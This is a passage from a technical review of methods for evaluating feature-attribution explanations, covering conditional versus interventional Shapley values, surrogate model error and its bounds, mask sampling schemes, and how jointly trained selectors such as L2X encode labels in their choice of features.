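For an imperfect model, subtracting one target from the other gives

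$$\bar f_y(x_S) - F(y \mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(X) - F(y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The gap between the targets is therefore the model's average error over all the ways to complete the input, and errors of opposite sign cancel. With only $x_1 = 1$ shown, the model in the example is 0.2 too low for one completion and 0.2 too high for the other, so both targets equal 0.7. With only $x_2 = 1$ shown, the errors are −0.2 and 0, so the targets differ by 0.1. Two targets can thus agree on many small subsets but disagree on the complete input.

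The drug survey shows that a real model can come close to the limit. The conditional scores there explained one fixed random forest, trained on all ten answers. The forest was right for 82.2% of the test respondents, while always guessing the more common answer would be right for about 57%. Its scores agreed with those from 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of the answers, when both sets were averaged over respondents. In the second set, the value of a subset was the average probability that its own forest gave to the true label.

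The agreement is informative because the subset forests share only the data with the fixed forest. As *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out, the predictions of models trained separately for each subset are not based on the full model. The test could also have failed. For the two-bit model that ignores $x_2$, the same scoring would give 0.02 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while retraining would give 0.03 to each. An accuracy of 82.2% does not rule out reaching the limit, which requires probabilities to be correct, not certain.

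Still, averages over respondents can agree even when individual explanations differ. Ten yes-or-no questions also allow only 1,024 possible inputs, so a forest is much more likely to learn the right probability for each of them than a network is for every possible retinal photograph.

### The model that hid its use of sex

In the census experiment, Frye and colleagues altered an income predictor to reduce its dependence on sex. The experiment tests what happens when two models make similar predictions for real people but compute them differently.

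The trick relies on redundant features. If the other features determine a person's sex, anyone can rewrite a model to compute sex from them instead of reading the sex field. The rewritten model makes the same predictions for real people, but splicing gives sex a score of zero.

Sex can't be reconstructed perfectly from census records, so Frye and colleagues approximated the trick by further training a network that used 13 features of about 49,000 people from the 1994 census. This training penalised any change in output when only the sex field was switched. Accuracy remained at 85%, and only the spliced score for sex fell to zero.

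Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional scores reflect the information a feature carries, regardless of the model's formula, and so are harder to manipulate. That seems right, but the zero score for sex is not simply an error, because if the penalty worked, switching the sex field has little effect on the altered network. A conditional score for sex could also be well above zero even for a network that never received the field, as long as it used features correlated with sex.

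Which score matters depends on the audit's purpose. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that removing a protected attribute from the data doesn't ensure equal treatment, because other features can encode it. An auditor with this concern wants the conditional score, while one who has to establish whether the system reads the protected field wants the spliced score.

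A surrogate trained on the census labels would help neither auditor. It would give identical scores to both networks and to any other network trained on those data, even one that reversed half of the predictions. Its scores would describe how sex relates to income in the census, which is a legitimate subject to study but doesn't show how any network behaves.

### The dispute over which features deserve credit

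*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines a disagreement among users of Shapley values. Some compute the conditional average $\bar f_y(x_S)$, which the paper calls the observational approach. Others replace the hidden values with values from random records, an approach called interventional in the paper and marginal elsewhere. Chen and colleagues argue that neither choice is right in general.

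The interventional side mainly objects that conditional scores can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the two bits in the example agree 90% of the time and the model still ignores $x_2$. Seeing $x_2 = 1$ now makes $x_1 = 1$ likely, so the average output rises from 0.60 to 0.68. For an input of two ones, the conditional scores are 0.06 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$, whereas splicing gives 0.10 and 0. The conditional scores violate Dummy, an axiom Sundararajan and Najmi proposed, which requires a feature that never affects the model's output to score zero. They still satisfy Shapley's own axioms, because revealing $x_2$ changes the value function.

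Chen and colleagues show the effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, it received conditional credit although it was not an input to the model, and the other features' scores shrank. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for detecting models that depend implicitly on an excluded sensitive feature, but it also makes the scores depend on which features an analyst lists.

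Chen and colleagues use the example of a bank to argue for the interventional choice. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the model ignores won't help. The researchers trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, then replaced up to ten of them with average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

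The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment adds little to it. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ is set to its average. The interventional ranking could hardly lose. Real applicants also can't always change one feature alone, since someone who raises their income may change their debts as well.

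Chen and colleagues illustrate the conditional choice with an example from cancer research, where a scientist wants to learn about the genes rather than one particular fitted model. They took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the expression levels of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because the conditional scores gave some credit to dropped genes that were correlated with the retained ones.

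However, interventional scores achieved similar results with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist can therefore get much of the benefit by choosing a different model.

Frye and colleagues give another example where splicing misleads, this time about a model's overall accuracy. Their synthetic data resemble a hospital where severe cases get more intensive treatment and die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. A decision tree reproduced this pattern exactly. Averaged over patients, the conditional score for treatment was positive, but the spliced score was negative, as if knowing the treatment made the predictions worse. Splicing gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as a mild case with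 intensive treatment.

### Why "true to the data" can still miss the data

Both sides of this dispute average the output of the original model without using the labels to fill in what it missed, so conditional scores are true to the data only as far as the model is. In the original example, where the bits are independent, the conditional and interventional scores are both 0.10 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Only a surrogate trained on labels shows that $x_2$ matters. Likewise, if the Lasso drops a gene that affects the drug response and is unrelated to every retained gene, that gene's conditional score is also zero.

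Whether to average the model's outputs or the true probabilities is thus a separate choice from whether to fill in hidden features conditionally or from random records. The first choice also comes up on the interventional side, where *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) defines one spliced value function for the fitted model and another for the true regression function, the average outcome given all the features. A surrogate label model always fills in hidden features conditionally, so its user makes only the first choice, by training it on labels or on the model's outputs.

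### Later replies

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a middle way. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier written one of the main papers on the interventional side with Janzing, but here they accept that splicing lets a developer hide bias in the model's behaviour on unreal inputs. They also maintain that conditional scores mistake correlation for influence. Their method splices as before but averages only over composites that fall within a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs:

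$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

The term $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to the values $x_S$ rather than observing them. In practice, a second classifier has to separate realistic composites from unrealistic ones.

The compromise works best when features are only loosely related. If the two bits agree 90% of the time, all four combinations occur, and a region that includes them all leaves the spliced scores unchanged. But if the bits always agree and the region excludes pairs that differ, the only input with $x_2 = 1$ is the one where both bits are 1. The unused bit then gets half the credit, as it would under the conditional method.

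Janzing and colleagues defend splicing on causal grounds. They treat the numbers entering the model as separate from the real quantities they record. Changing a recorded income leaves the other recorded fields alone, so splicing correctly describes the effect on the output. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that this covers only what causes the model to change its prediction, which matters to an engineer, and not what causes the outcome itself, which matters to a scientist. Conditional scores don't identify the causes of the outcome either, since a correlated feature can get credit without causing anything.

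Six years after Chen and colleagues, researchers have not settled on one choice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations* describes the marginal view as dominant, while Olsen and Christensen, also writing in 2026, describe conditional Shapley values as standard. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use splicing by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, and recommends that researchers report the value function they used. That is good advice, but researchers should also name the surrogate's training target, because "conditional" describes both columns of the table above.

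### Both targets in one paper

The 2023 paper by Jethani and colleagues describes its surrogate as approximating both the data and the model. Its training objective compares the surrogate with $F(y \mid x)$, the label distribution of the data, and gives $F(y \mid x_S)$ as the optimum. Its appendix describes the surrogate as simulating the removal of features from the original model by averaging over their conditional distribution. Both descriptions fit the same surrogate only if the original model has reached the optimal-model limit.

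Jethani and colleagues compare the original model and the surrogate on complete inputs. Both had an AUROC of 0.997 on heart recordings, while the original and the surrogate had, respectively, 0.947 and 0.951 on retinal photographs and 0.775 and 0.774 on hospital discharge notes. Random masking therefore barely reduced the surrogate's ranking performance, but this doesn't show that the surrogate approximates the original, because two models can rank patients equally well for different reasons.

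In the two-bit example, the model that ignores $x_2$ has the same AUROC as a model that ignores $x_1$ and outputs 0.7 when $x_2 = 1$, because swapping the bits turns one model into the other. Yet for an input of two ones, the entire 0.10 is due to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second. Checking whether a surrogate can stand in for a particular model therefore requires comparing their probabilities input by input.

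## How wrong a surrogate is, and how that is measured

When a surrogate imitates a model, anyone can run that model on a complete input and compare its probabilities with the surrogate's. This isn't possible for a surrogate trained on labels, because each record contains a single label and not the probability behind it. Researchers have to infer the surrogate's error from how well it predicts labels, which gives only a lower bound.

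### What the observed loss reveals

Fix a subset $S$ and write $q(y \mid x_S)$ for the surrogate's answer when only $S$ is shown. Its expected log loss is the average log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so it splits into entropy and KL divergence just as the training objective did:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(y \mid x_S)\bigr] = H_S + \Delta_S,$$

with $H_S$ for the average entropy of the label given $x_S$ and $\Delta_S$ for the surrogate error on $S$. Test data provide an estimate of $L_S$ but not of the two parts separately.

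In the example with two independent bits, the right answer for the input "1, hidden" is 0.7. A surrogate that returns 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.639 on that input, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.028 is due to the surrogate's error. A perfect surrogate would have the same expected loss if the right answer were 0.663. Someone who knows only the loss therefore can't tell whether the surrogate is wrong or the label is slightly less predictable.

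A second model helps a little. If models A and B make predictions from the same subset, the entropy cancels in the difference between their losses:

$$L_S^A - L_S^B = \Delta_S^A - \Delta_S^B \le \Delta_S^A.$$

If B's loss is lower by 0.028, then A's error is at least 0.028. It could be much larger, because B may also be inaccurate. Failing to find a better model therefore doesn't show that A is good. The comparison also needs enough test records. In the example, distinguishing an answer of 0.8 from one of 0.7 takes about 300 records with that input, the number at which the difference in loss reaches twice its standard error.

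The loss is also an upper bound on the error, because entropy is never negative. This bound is usually weak, and it is of little use unless the label is almost certain given the shown features.

All of this assumes that the test records come from the same distribution as the training records. For retinal photographs, Jethani and colleagues (2023) scored explanations on 2,500 images, with equal numbers of each of the five disease grades. In the full dataset, 73.5% of the images are normal and only 2% show the most severe grade. With the whole image hidden, a surrogate that had learned the dataset's proportions perfectly would have a loss of 2.49 on the balanced images, compared with 1.61 for a model that gave each grade a probability of 0.2. The difference of 0.88 comes entirely from the choice of test images, but it could be mistaken for a large surrogate error. Reweighting the classes during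 training would change this difference, although Jethani and colleagues do not mention doing so.

### Where the error comes from

Even a very flexible model has only a finite number of records to learn from. Suppose someone estimates a yes-or-no label by counting within each group of records that share the same shown values. With $n_g$ records in a group and a right probability $p$, the estimate has a variance of $p(1-p)/n_g$. For small mistakes the KL divergence is about the squared mistake divided by $2p(1-p)$, so the expected error in the group is about $1/(2n_g)$. Averaged over $G$ groups and $n$ records in all, it is

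$$\Delta_S \approx \frac{G}{2n}.$$

With 10,000 records, showing two binary features gives 4 groups and an error of about 0.0002, while showing eight gives 256 groups and an error of about 0.013. The formula fails when groups are so small that some counts are zero. It also doesn't describe how a neural network learns, because a network applies what it learns from one group to similar ones instead of counting within each group. A network's error probably still grows with the number of features shown, because there is more to learn from the same records. Jethani and colleagues (2023) likewise suggest that subsets with few features may be easier for their surrogate to fit.

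A surrogate also has to divide its capacity among subsets of features. In the 2023 experiments it had the same architecture as the original model, so a network built for one prediction task had to handle $2^{289}$ tasks for retinal photographs, one for each subset. The resulting error is smaller when the tasks are similar. Hiding one block of a photograph rarely changes which patterns in the other blocks are useful for prediction, but in some data the meaning of one feature depends completely on another.

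Optimisation also adds error, because training may stop before the weights reach their best values. The surrogates in the 2023 paper were trained with the original models' procedure, which stopped once the validation loss had not improved for ten passes. A surrogate's validation loss is an average over masks, and improving the outputs for an uncommon kind of mask would barely change it. Training can therefore stop while those outputs are still poor.

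Training the surrogate again from a different random start gives some idea of this error without any labels. If two surrogates return distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the same masked input, they can't both be right. Whatever the right distribution is, the average of their two errors is at least

$$-\log \sum_y \sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)}.$$

For answers of 0.7 and 0.8, this gives 0.0067. But two surrogates that agree may share a mistake, for instance because both learned from the same unrepresentative records.

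The last way a surrogate can go wrong is through miscalibration. A model is calibrated if, among all inputs for which it returns 0.7, the label occurs 70% of the time. Let $c$ be the actual frequency of each label among the inputs that get the answer $q$. On a fixed subset the surrogate error then splits in two:

$$\Delta_S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F(y \mid x_S)\,\|\,c)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,q)\bigr].$$

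The second term is the miscalibration, which can be estimated from labelled test data because it depends only on the surrogate's answers and observed frequencies. The first term is the error from giving the same answer to inputs whose right probabilities differ, and those probabilities are again unknown. The two-bit model that ignores $x_2$ is perfectly calibrated, yet its error on complete inputs averages 0.051. A calibration check therefore gives another lower bound on the surrogate's error.

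Running that check separately for different masks is also important. Suppose a surrogate for the two bits returns 0.65 when only $x_1 = 1$ is shown, when only $x_2 = 1$ is shown, and when nothing is shown. The right answers are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. With fair-coin masks, the case with nothing shown is as common as the other two together, so the label occurs in exactly 65% of the inputs that get this answer, and the surrogate looks perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong in all three cases.

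### Masks that training never produces

The proof that a surrogate learns the right probabilities requires every mask to have a probability above zero. Choosing masks by flipping a fair coin for each feature meets this condition for any number of features, but in practice the condition guarantees very little.

Take 100 features and keep each with probability 0.5. The number of masks that show five features or fewer is

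$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k} = 79{,}375{,}496,$$

out of $2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$ masks in all. The chance of drawing one is about 6 in $10^{23}$. A training run might draw ten million masks, and it would have to be repeated more than a million billion times before even one such mask became likely. Yet explanations are often this small, since a short list of features is easier for a person to read.

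Covert and colleagues raise the same concern when they explain why they draw the number of shown features uniformly. With fair coins, nearly all the masks show about half the features. Here is how several ways of drawing masks compare for 100 features:

| How the masks are drawn | 5 or fewer shown | 40 to 60 shown | All 100 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin for each feature | 6 in $10^{23}$ | 96.5% | 8 in $10^{31}$ |
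| Number shown uniform from 0 to 100 | 5.9% | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| Weights from the Shapley formula | 6.0% | 21.0% | never |
| Weights used to fit SHAP scores | 22.5% | 8.2% | never |

Another easy way to implement the uniform scheme is to draw a single probability between 0 and 1 for each mask, then keep each feature with that probability. The third row is the scheme that Frye and colleagues use to train their surrogate, assuming that the feature to be scored is also picked at random. It is almost the same as the uniform scheme, but it always hides at least one feature. The last row is the weighting from the least-squares calculation in SHAP-S and SHAP-KL, which handles the empty and complete inputs separately.

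As the first and last rows show, an analyst who trains a surrogate with fair coins and then uses it to compute SHAP scores takes 45% of the values from masks that show at most five or at least 95 features, and training almost certainly included none of those masks. The surrogate will still return probabilities for them, and these may be good, but the training objective did nothing to ensure it.

When mask sizes are drawn uniformly, only about a fifth of the training uses medium-sized masks, compared with nearly all of it when fair coin flips choose the features. A network of limited capacity may therefore fit those masks less well. This seems a good tradeoff for explanations, which mostly use a few features.

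The uniform scheme doesn't cover most individual subsets either. Ten million draws would include about 99,000 masks with exactly one feature shown, or 990 for each feature. They would include about as many with five features shown, but there are 75 million subsets of that size, so training would reach at most 0.13% of them. The network has to generalize from these to the rest. The uniform scheme makes this more plausible because the network has at least trained on inputs with as little information.

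Jethani and colleagues (2021) used EVAL-X well outside the range of its training masks. They trained it on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, showing each pixel with probability 1/2, so a typical mask shows about 392 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14. They then used it to assess explanation methods, including one that selected a single pixel. A training mask has about a 1 in $10^{233}$ chance of showing exactly one pixel.

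### One surrogate against 2,048 separate models

The 2021 comparison with 2,048 separate models is the most direct test of what sharing one network costs. Its three synthetic datasets have eleven independent features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The sign of the eleventh feature decides which of two formulas sets the probability of the label. On the first dataset, for example, a negative $x_{11}$ gives

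$$F(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{x_1 x_2}},$$

while otherwise the probability depends on the squares of $x_3$ to $x_6$. The training and test sets had 10,000 records each.

Four methods selected features for every test record. BASE-X, the only one not yet described, is a control built by Jethani and colleagues. It trains the selector and predictor jointly, as L2X and INVASE do, but uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure. The table gives the AUROC of the predictions that EVAL-X and the separate model for each subset made from the selected features.

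| Dataset | Predictions from | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | EVAL-X | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| First | Separate models | 0.798 | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.759 |
| Second | EVAL-X | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.771 |
| Second | Separate models | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.788 | 0.776 |
| Third | EVAL-X | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.848 |
| Third | Separate models | 0.876 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.849 |

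On the second and third datasets, EVAL-X is never more than 0.005 too low. On the first, it is too low by amounts ranging from 0.011 for BASE-X to 0.027 for INVASE. This variation matters more than the average error, because EVAL-X would still rank the methods correctly if it were too low by the same amount for all of them. The error varies because each method selects different subsets. REAL-X's lead over BASE-X is 0.012 when measured with EVAL-X and 0.025 when measured with the separate models.

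The change in order between L2X and INVASE, by contrast, may be partly due to chance. L2X's AUROC is 0.002 higher than INVASE's when measured with EVAL-X and 0.008 lower when measured with the separate models. With 10,000 test records, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.005, and the paper reports no uncertainty for these figures.

It is unclear why the shortfall is largest on the first dataset. The product $x_1 x_2$ is hard to learn, but the second dataset contains it too, and EVAL-X does well there. The product is hard because a surrogate can learn about it only from masks that show both features, which is one mask in four under fair coins. For example, if $x_{11}$ is negative and $x_1 = 2$, the label has a probability of 0.02 when $x_2$ is 2 and 0.98 when $x_2$ is −2. With $x_2$ hidden, the two cases average to exactly 0.5, whatever $x_1$ is. One difference between the datasets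 is that the second and third share a formula in which some features always push the probability the same way. A higher $x_9$, for instance, always lowers it. The first dataset has only the product and the squares, and no feature in them always pushes the probability in one direction.

EVAL-X also gets much less training on each subset than a separate model would. The explanation methods were trained for 1,000 passes over the data. If EVAL-X was too, it processed ten million masked records, or about 4,900 for each subset, while a separate model trained for as many passes would process ten million for its one subset. Longer training might therefore reduce the shortfall on the first dataset, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it is due to limited capacity.

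Jethani and colleagues treat the separate models as the ground truth. But those models also learned from a finite sample, and the comparison does not detect any error they share with EVAL-X. This problem was avoidable because the features are independent and the formulas are known. One can compute $F(y \mid x_S)$ for any record by drawing the hidden features from a normal distribution and averaging the resulting probabilities. The divergence from these averages to EVAL-X's outputs would be the surrogate error, with no need for a lower bound.

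Finally, eleven features are too few to reveal the problem with masks. If a fair coin flip decides whether each feature is shown, five or fewer of the eleven are shown exactly half the time, and each of the 2,048 masks comes up thousands of times. The good results on two of the datasets are encouraging for sharing a network, but they are little evidence of how well a surrogate would work with 784 pixels.

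### The check on complete inputs

Separate models are infeasible for large inputs, so Jethani and colleagues (2023) instead compared the surrogate with the original model on complete inputs. The two AUROCs differed by at most 0.004 on each of the three datasets. They reasonably call this a sanity check, since the difference would probably have been larger if random masking had ruined the network.

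The check covers only the complete set of features. For the photographs, that leaves about $10^{87}$ subsets untested, including every subset that could serve as an explanation. A surrogate could be excellent on complete images and poor on images with ten visible blocks, or the reverse. Fair-coin masks would almost never produce either kind of image in training.

AUROC also does not detect miscalibration. Suppose a surrogate for the two bits is overconfident and doubles all its log-odds. It returns 0.988 instead of 0.9 when both bits are 1, but its outputs of 0.5 do not change. The inputs are still ranked in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. However, the KL divergence is now 0.127 for the input with two ones and 0.032 on average over complete inputs. This error matters for explanation methods such as SHAP-KL because they use the probabilities.

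The surrogate's AUROC of 0.951 on the retinal images is also hard to judge, because what counts as a good score depends on the mix of grades in the test set. With five grades, there are several ways to compute an AUROC, and the paper uses micro-averaging, which pools every pairing of an image with a grade and measures how often a correct pairing scores higher than an incorrect one. A model that returned the dataset's natural grade proportions for every image would score 0.889 on a test set with those proportions, but 0.5 on one with equal numbers of each grade.

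The test set had 584 discharge notes, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The difference between the two models' AUROCs has a smaller standard error because both models were scored on the same notes, but their agreement to within 0.001 is partly luck.

Comparing the two models' log losses on complete inputs would be more informative and take just as little computation. If the original model had the lower loss, the difference would be a lower bound on the surrogate's error on complete inputs. This comparison would still not test the surrogate on the other subsets.

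### Squared error against the original model

The mean squared error (MSE) that Frye and colleagues minimise in training is also their measure of accuracy on test records, and it covers all subset sizes. It compares the estimate $g_y(x_S)$ with the original model's output on the complete record, because the conditional average $\bar f_y(x_S)$ is as hard to observe as the subset label distribution. It splits in the same way as the log loss:

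$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_y(x) - \bar f_y(x_S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f_y(x_S) - g_y(x_S))^2\bigr].$$

The first term is how much the model's output still varies once $x_S$ is known. As with the entropy, no estimator can reduce it. The second term is the squared error of the estimate. Using the model's probabilities as targets removes the randomness of individual labels, but part of the record is still hidden, so the error still can't be determined from the measured total.

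The drug survey is the exception because Frye and colleagues could estimate the first term by looking up matching records. The square root of each method's excess over that term is its typical mistake in probability, which is about 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for the generative model and 0.14 for splicing. A mistake of 0.02 is small for most purposes, and it may be an overestimate. A respondent with an unusual combination of answers may match nobody else in the test data, which makes the best achievable value look lower than it is.

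For two classes, the KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference in probability. The mean divergence from the conditional average is therefore at least 0.020 for the generative model and at least 0.001 for the surrogate. The squared difference gives no comparable upper limit, because a small error near a probability of zero can make the divergence very large.

On the other three datasets the first term is unknown, so the comparison gives only bounds. The surrogate's total is lower than the generative model's by 0.0093 on the abalone data, 0.0050 on the census data and 0.0136 on the handwritten digits, so the generative model's typical mistake is at least 0.10, 0.07 and 0.12 respectively. The surrogate's typical mistake is at most the square root of its own total, which is 0.14, 0.16 and 0.11. There was no better model to compare it with, so the comparison gives no lower bound.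 These surrogates could be as accurate as the one for the drug survey or several times less accurate.

The figure for digits also makes both methods look a little more accurate than they are. Most of the ten class probabilities for a given image are close to zero and easy to get right, so averaging over all the classes understates the errors in the one or two that matter.

Over the ten repeated trainings on the drug data, the surrogate's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.0002 and the generative model's had one of 0.0007, so the gap of 0.0095 between their scores is not due to a lucky training run. However, two surrogates with the same overall score can still disagree about an individual respondent.

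A single average over all subsets can also hide where the mistakes are. The Shapley weights give each subset size about the same influence, so subsets of one or two answers make up a fifth of the average in the drug survey. In a problem with 100 features, subsets of that size would make up a fiftieth. A surrogate could be badly wrong on the small subsets that people use as explanations, and its overall score would hardly change. Reporting the error separately for each subset size would reveal this, and it only requires regrouping the existing test results.

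## When the choice of features carries the answer

The errors described so far arise in surrogates trained on random masks. L2X and INVASE instead train a predictor jointly with a selector that computes each mask from the complete input, so the predictor learns $F(y \mid x_S, s)$ rather than $F(y \mid x_S)$.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give an example of encoding, where the choice of features carries information about the label that the features' values do not. Suppose a selector reads a patient's complete record, then shows only the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and only their hair colour if a common cold is likely. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia. But a predictor trained on these selections can diagnose as accurately as one with the complete record, because seeing any height means pneumonia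 is likely.

### How few features it takes

In 2021 Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training rewards the selector for encoding the label in its choice of features. Their theorem assumes that the complete input determines the label and that the selector is penalized for each feature it shows. If there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution shows at most one feature per input.

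In the proof, the selector classifies the input itself and uses the mask to encode the class. With $d$ features, one mask shows nothing and $d$ masks show a single feature, so the selector can encode up to $d + 1$ classes while showing at most one feature. Showing more would increase the penalty on the number of features without improving the prediction. An image with 784 pixels has 785 such masks, which is more than enough to encode ten digits.

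The choice of features can encode the prediction even when labels are uncertain, because the predictor can learn separate label probabilities for each mask. With 100 features and a yes-or-no label, the 101 masks that select at most one feature are enough to encode any whole-percentage probability of "yes" from 0 to 100. L2X limits the number of selected features instead of penalizing each one, but Jethani and colleagues argue that it also encodes predictions if the user sets the limit as low as accuracy allows.

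### Features that only decide which others matter

Joint training also tends to hide features whose only role is to determine which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues use the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the better guide to the patient's risk of dying. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to show, then leave troponin out. The predictor can infer which rule applies from the type of image it receives. Showing troponin would add to the training penalty without improving the prediction, so the best joint solution omits it, and readers of the explanation can't see why that image mattered.

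In the three synthetic datasets with eleven features, $x_{11}$ has this role, so it matters for every record. REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks, selected it every time. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X selected it for between 24% and 62% of records, depending on the dataset, although in theory they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and, in L2X, to a feature limit high enough to allow an extra one.

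REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X did, though fewer than L2X. On the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% for both INVASE and BASE-X and 22.0% for L2X. Jethani and colleagues tuned each method separately for accuracy, which left REAL-X with a penalty of 0.05 per selected feature and INVASE with 0.2. A lower penalty discourages extra features less, so it probably explains part of both differences from INVASE.

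A selector that encodes should do well with its own predictor and worse with a surrogate that can't use the code, but surrogate error can produce a similar drop. On the first dataset, INVASE's own predictor had an AUROC of 0.803, while EVAL-X had 0.740 on the same selections. The 2,048 separate models, which can't use the code either, had 0.767, so more than two fifths of the apparent drop came from EVAL-X's inaccuracy. For L2X, the drop disappears when the separate models are used, since they had 0.759 and its own predictor had 0.752.

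### Digits from a single pixel

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier that received whole images was right 97.8% of the time. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping the method's own predictor within five percentage points of that accuracy. They then gave the selected pixels to EVAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
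|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X needed only one pixel per image. BASE-X selected a few pixels or none for some digits, such as 1 and 7. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. REAL-X's selections followed the strokes or covered regions that distinguish one digit from another.

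A model that answered "1" every time would also score 11.4%, because the digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test images. EVAL-X probably gave nearly the same answer for every one-pixel image. We can't tell from this score whether single pixels reveal that little or EVAL-X failed because its training almost never includes such inputs. A perfect surrogate's accuracy could be quite different, since ink in a place where few digits have any narrows down the possibilities.

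The label probabilities given a single pixel can be estimated without a surrogate, by counting how often each digit occurs among the 60,000 training images for each brightness level of that pixel. The case against L2X doesn't depend on the result, because it is hard to see how the brightness of one pixel could identify a digit 96% of the time. The theorem also explains how the selector could reach that accuracy by encoding the digit in its choice of pixel.

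REAL-X's drop from 93.8% to 86.7% has a different cause. Its own predictor trains on random masks, just as EVAL-X does, so both models approximate the same subset label distributions. If neither had any error, their accuracies would be equal. The seven-point gap is therefore surrogate error, and the selector probably widens it. The selector trains to maximise its own predictor's score, so it learns to choose masks for which that score is too high. EVAL-X has different errors, so these masks don't raise its accuracy in the same way.

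### The radiologists' ranking

Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half showing an enlarged heart and the rest normal. A doctor diagnoses the condition by comparing the widths of the heart and chest, so a useful explanation should show the edges of both. A classifier given the whole image was right 78.0% of the time. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time and BASE-X's 74.3%, but EVAL-X's accuracy on their selections was only 54.0% and 51.7%. With 300 test images, neither EVAL-X result is clearly better than guessing.

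Two radiologists then looked at the selections for 50 X-rays, in random order, and ranked the four methods by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57.

This is a good test for encoding because the radiologists didn't know the selectors' codes and could use only what was visible. It also doesn't depend on a surrogate. However, selections that show more of the image have an advantage, and the methods didn't have to show equal amounts. The ranking also doesn't establish that REAL-X's selections include every region that influenced them, since a radiologist can't tell which hidden regions affected the choice.

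### Why retraining has the same weakness

Another way to evaluate explanations is to retrain the classifier on masked data. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scored features from every record and trains a new model on the rest. A large loss of accuracy counts as evidence of a good explanation. The new model was trained on masked inputs, but the explanation method chose the masks based on the inputs. As Jethani and colleagues point out, the model can learn whatever information that choice encodes.

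ROAR can underrate a good explanation when the shape of the removed region reveals the label. Suppose a method finds exactly the strokes of each handwritten digit, and ROAR replaces them with grey. The grey patch left by a 7 is still shaped like a 7, so the retrained model stays accurate and the method gets a poor score.

ROAR can also fail to detect an encoding explanation. Puli and colleagues show this with three independent fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A selector shows only $a$ when $c = 1$ and only $b$ when $c = 0$. Once ROAR removes the selected bit, the other two carry no information about the label, so accuracy falls to chance and the explanation gets the best possible score, even though it omits $c$, which determined which bit to show.

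In 2022 Rong and colleagues proposed one of several repairs, which refines the values that replace the removed features. If the replacements look like real data, a retrained model has more trouble detecting which features were removed. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that most attribution methods define their scores relative to a particular baseline value, so using other replacement values may bias the evaluation.

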